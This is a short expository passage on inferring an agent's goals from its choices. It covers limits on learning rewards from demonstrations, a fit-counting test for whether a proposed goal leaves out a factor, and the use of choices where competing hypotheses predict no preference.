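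Villin and colleagues prove a version of this. Part of their limit on how badly a learned reward can do in a new environment shrinks as the program sees more demonstrations. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it. Even Amin and Singh's experimenter, who can build any environment, starts from a fixed list of states. If the list describes jobs only by a worker's own pay and their peers' pay, the experimenter can't vary seniority.

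Testers can check whether a proposed goal leaves something out by counting how many choices fit it. If the villager follows relative income 90% of the time, about 90 of 100 varied choices should fit, give or take 3 or so. If only 70 fit, it probably cares about something else as well. Real job advertisements are useful for this test because they differ in many ways the tester didn't plan. But if the most senior person at every firm is also the best paid, the villager's choices will fit relative income even if it actually cares about seniority.

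Another approach is to offer the villager a choice in which neither of our hypotheses predicts a preference, such as two jobs with equal pay and equally paid colleagues. If the villager keeps choosing the same one, we can list how the jobs differ and test those differences next. The idea comes from the mazes that Villin and colleagues' program tended to pick. In many of them, walls blocked every goal, and the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that none of the squares it could reach was more rewarding than the others.
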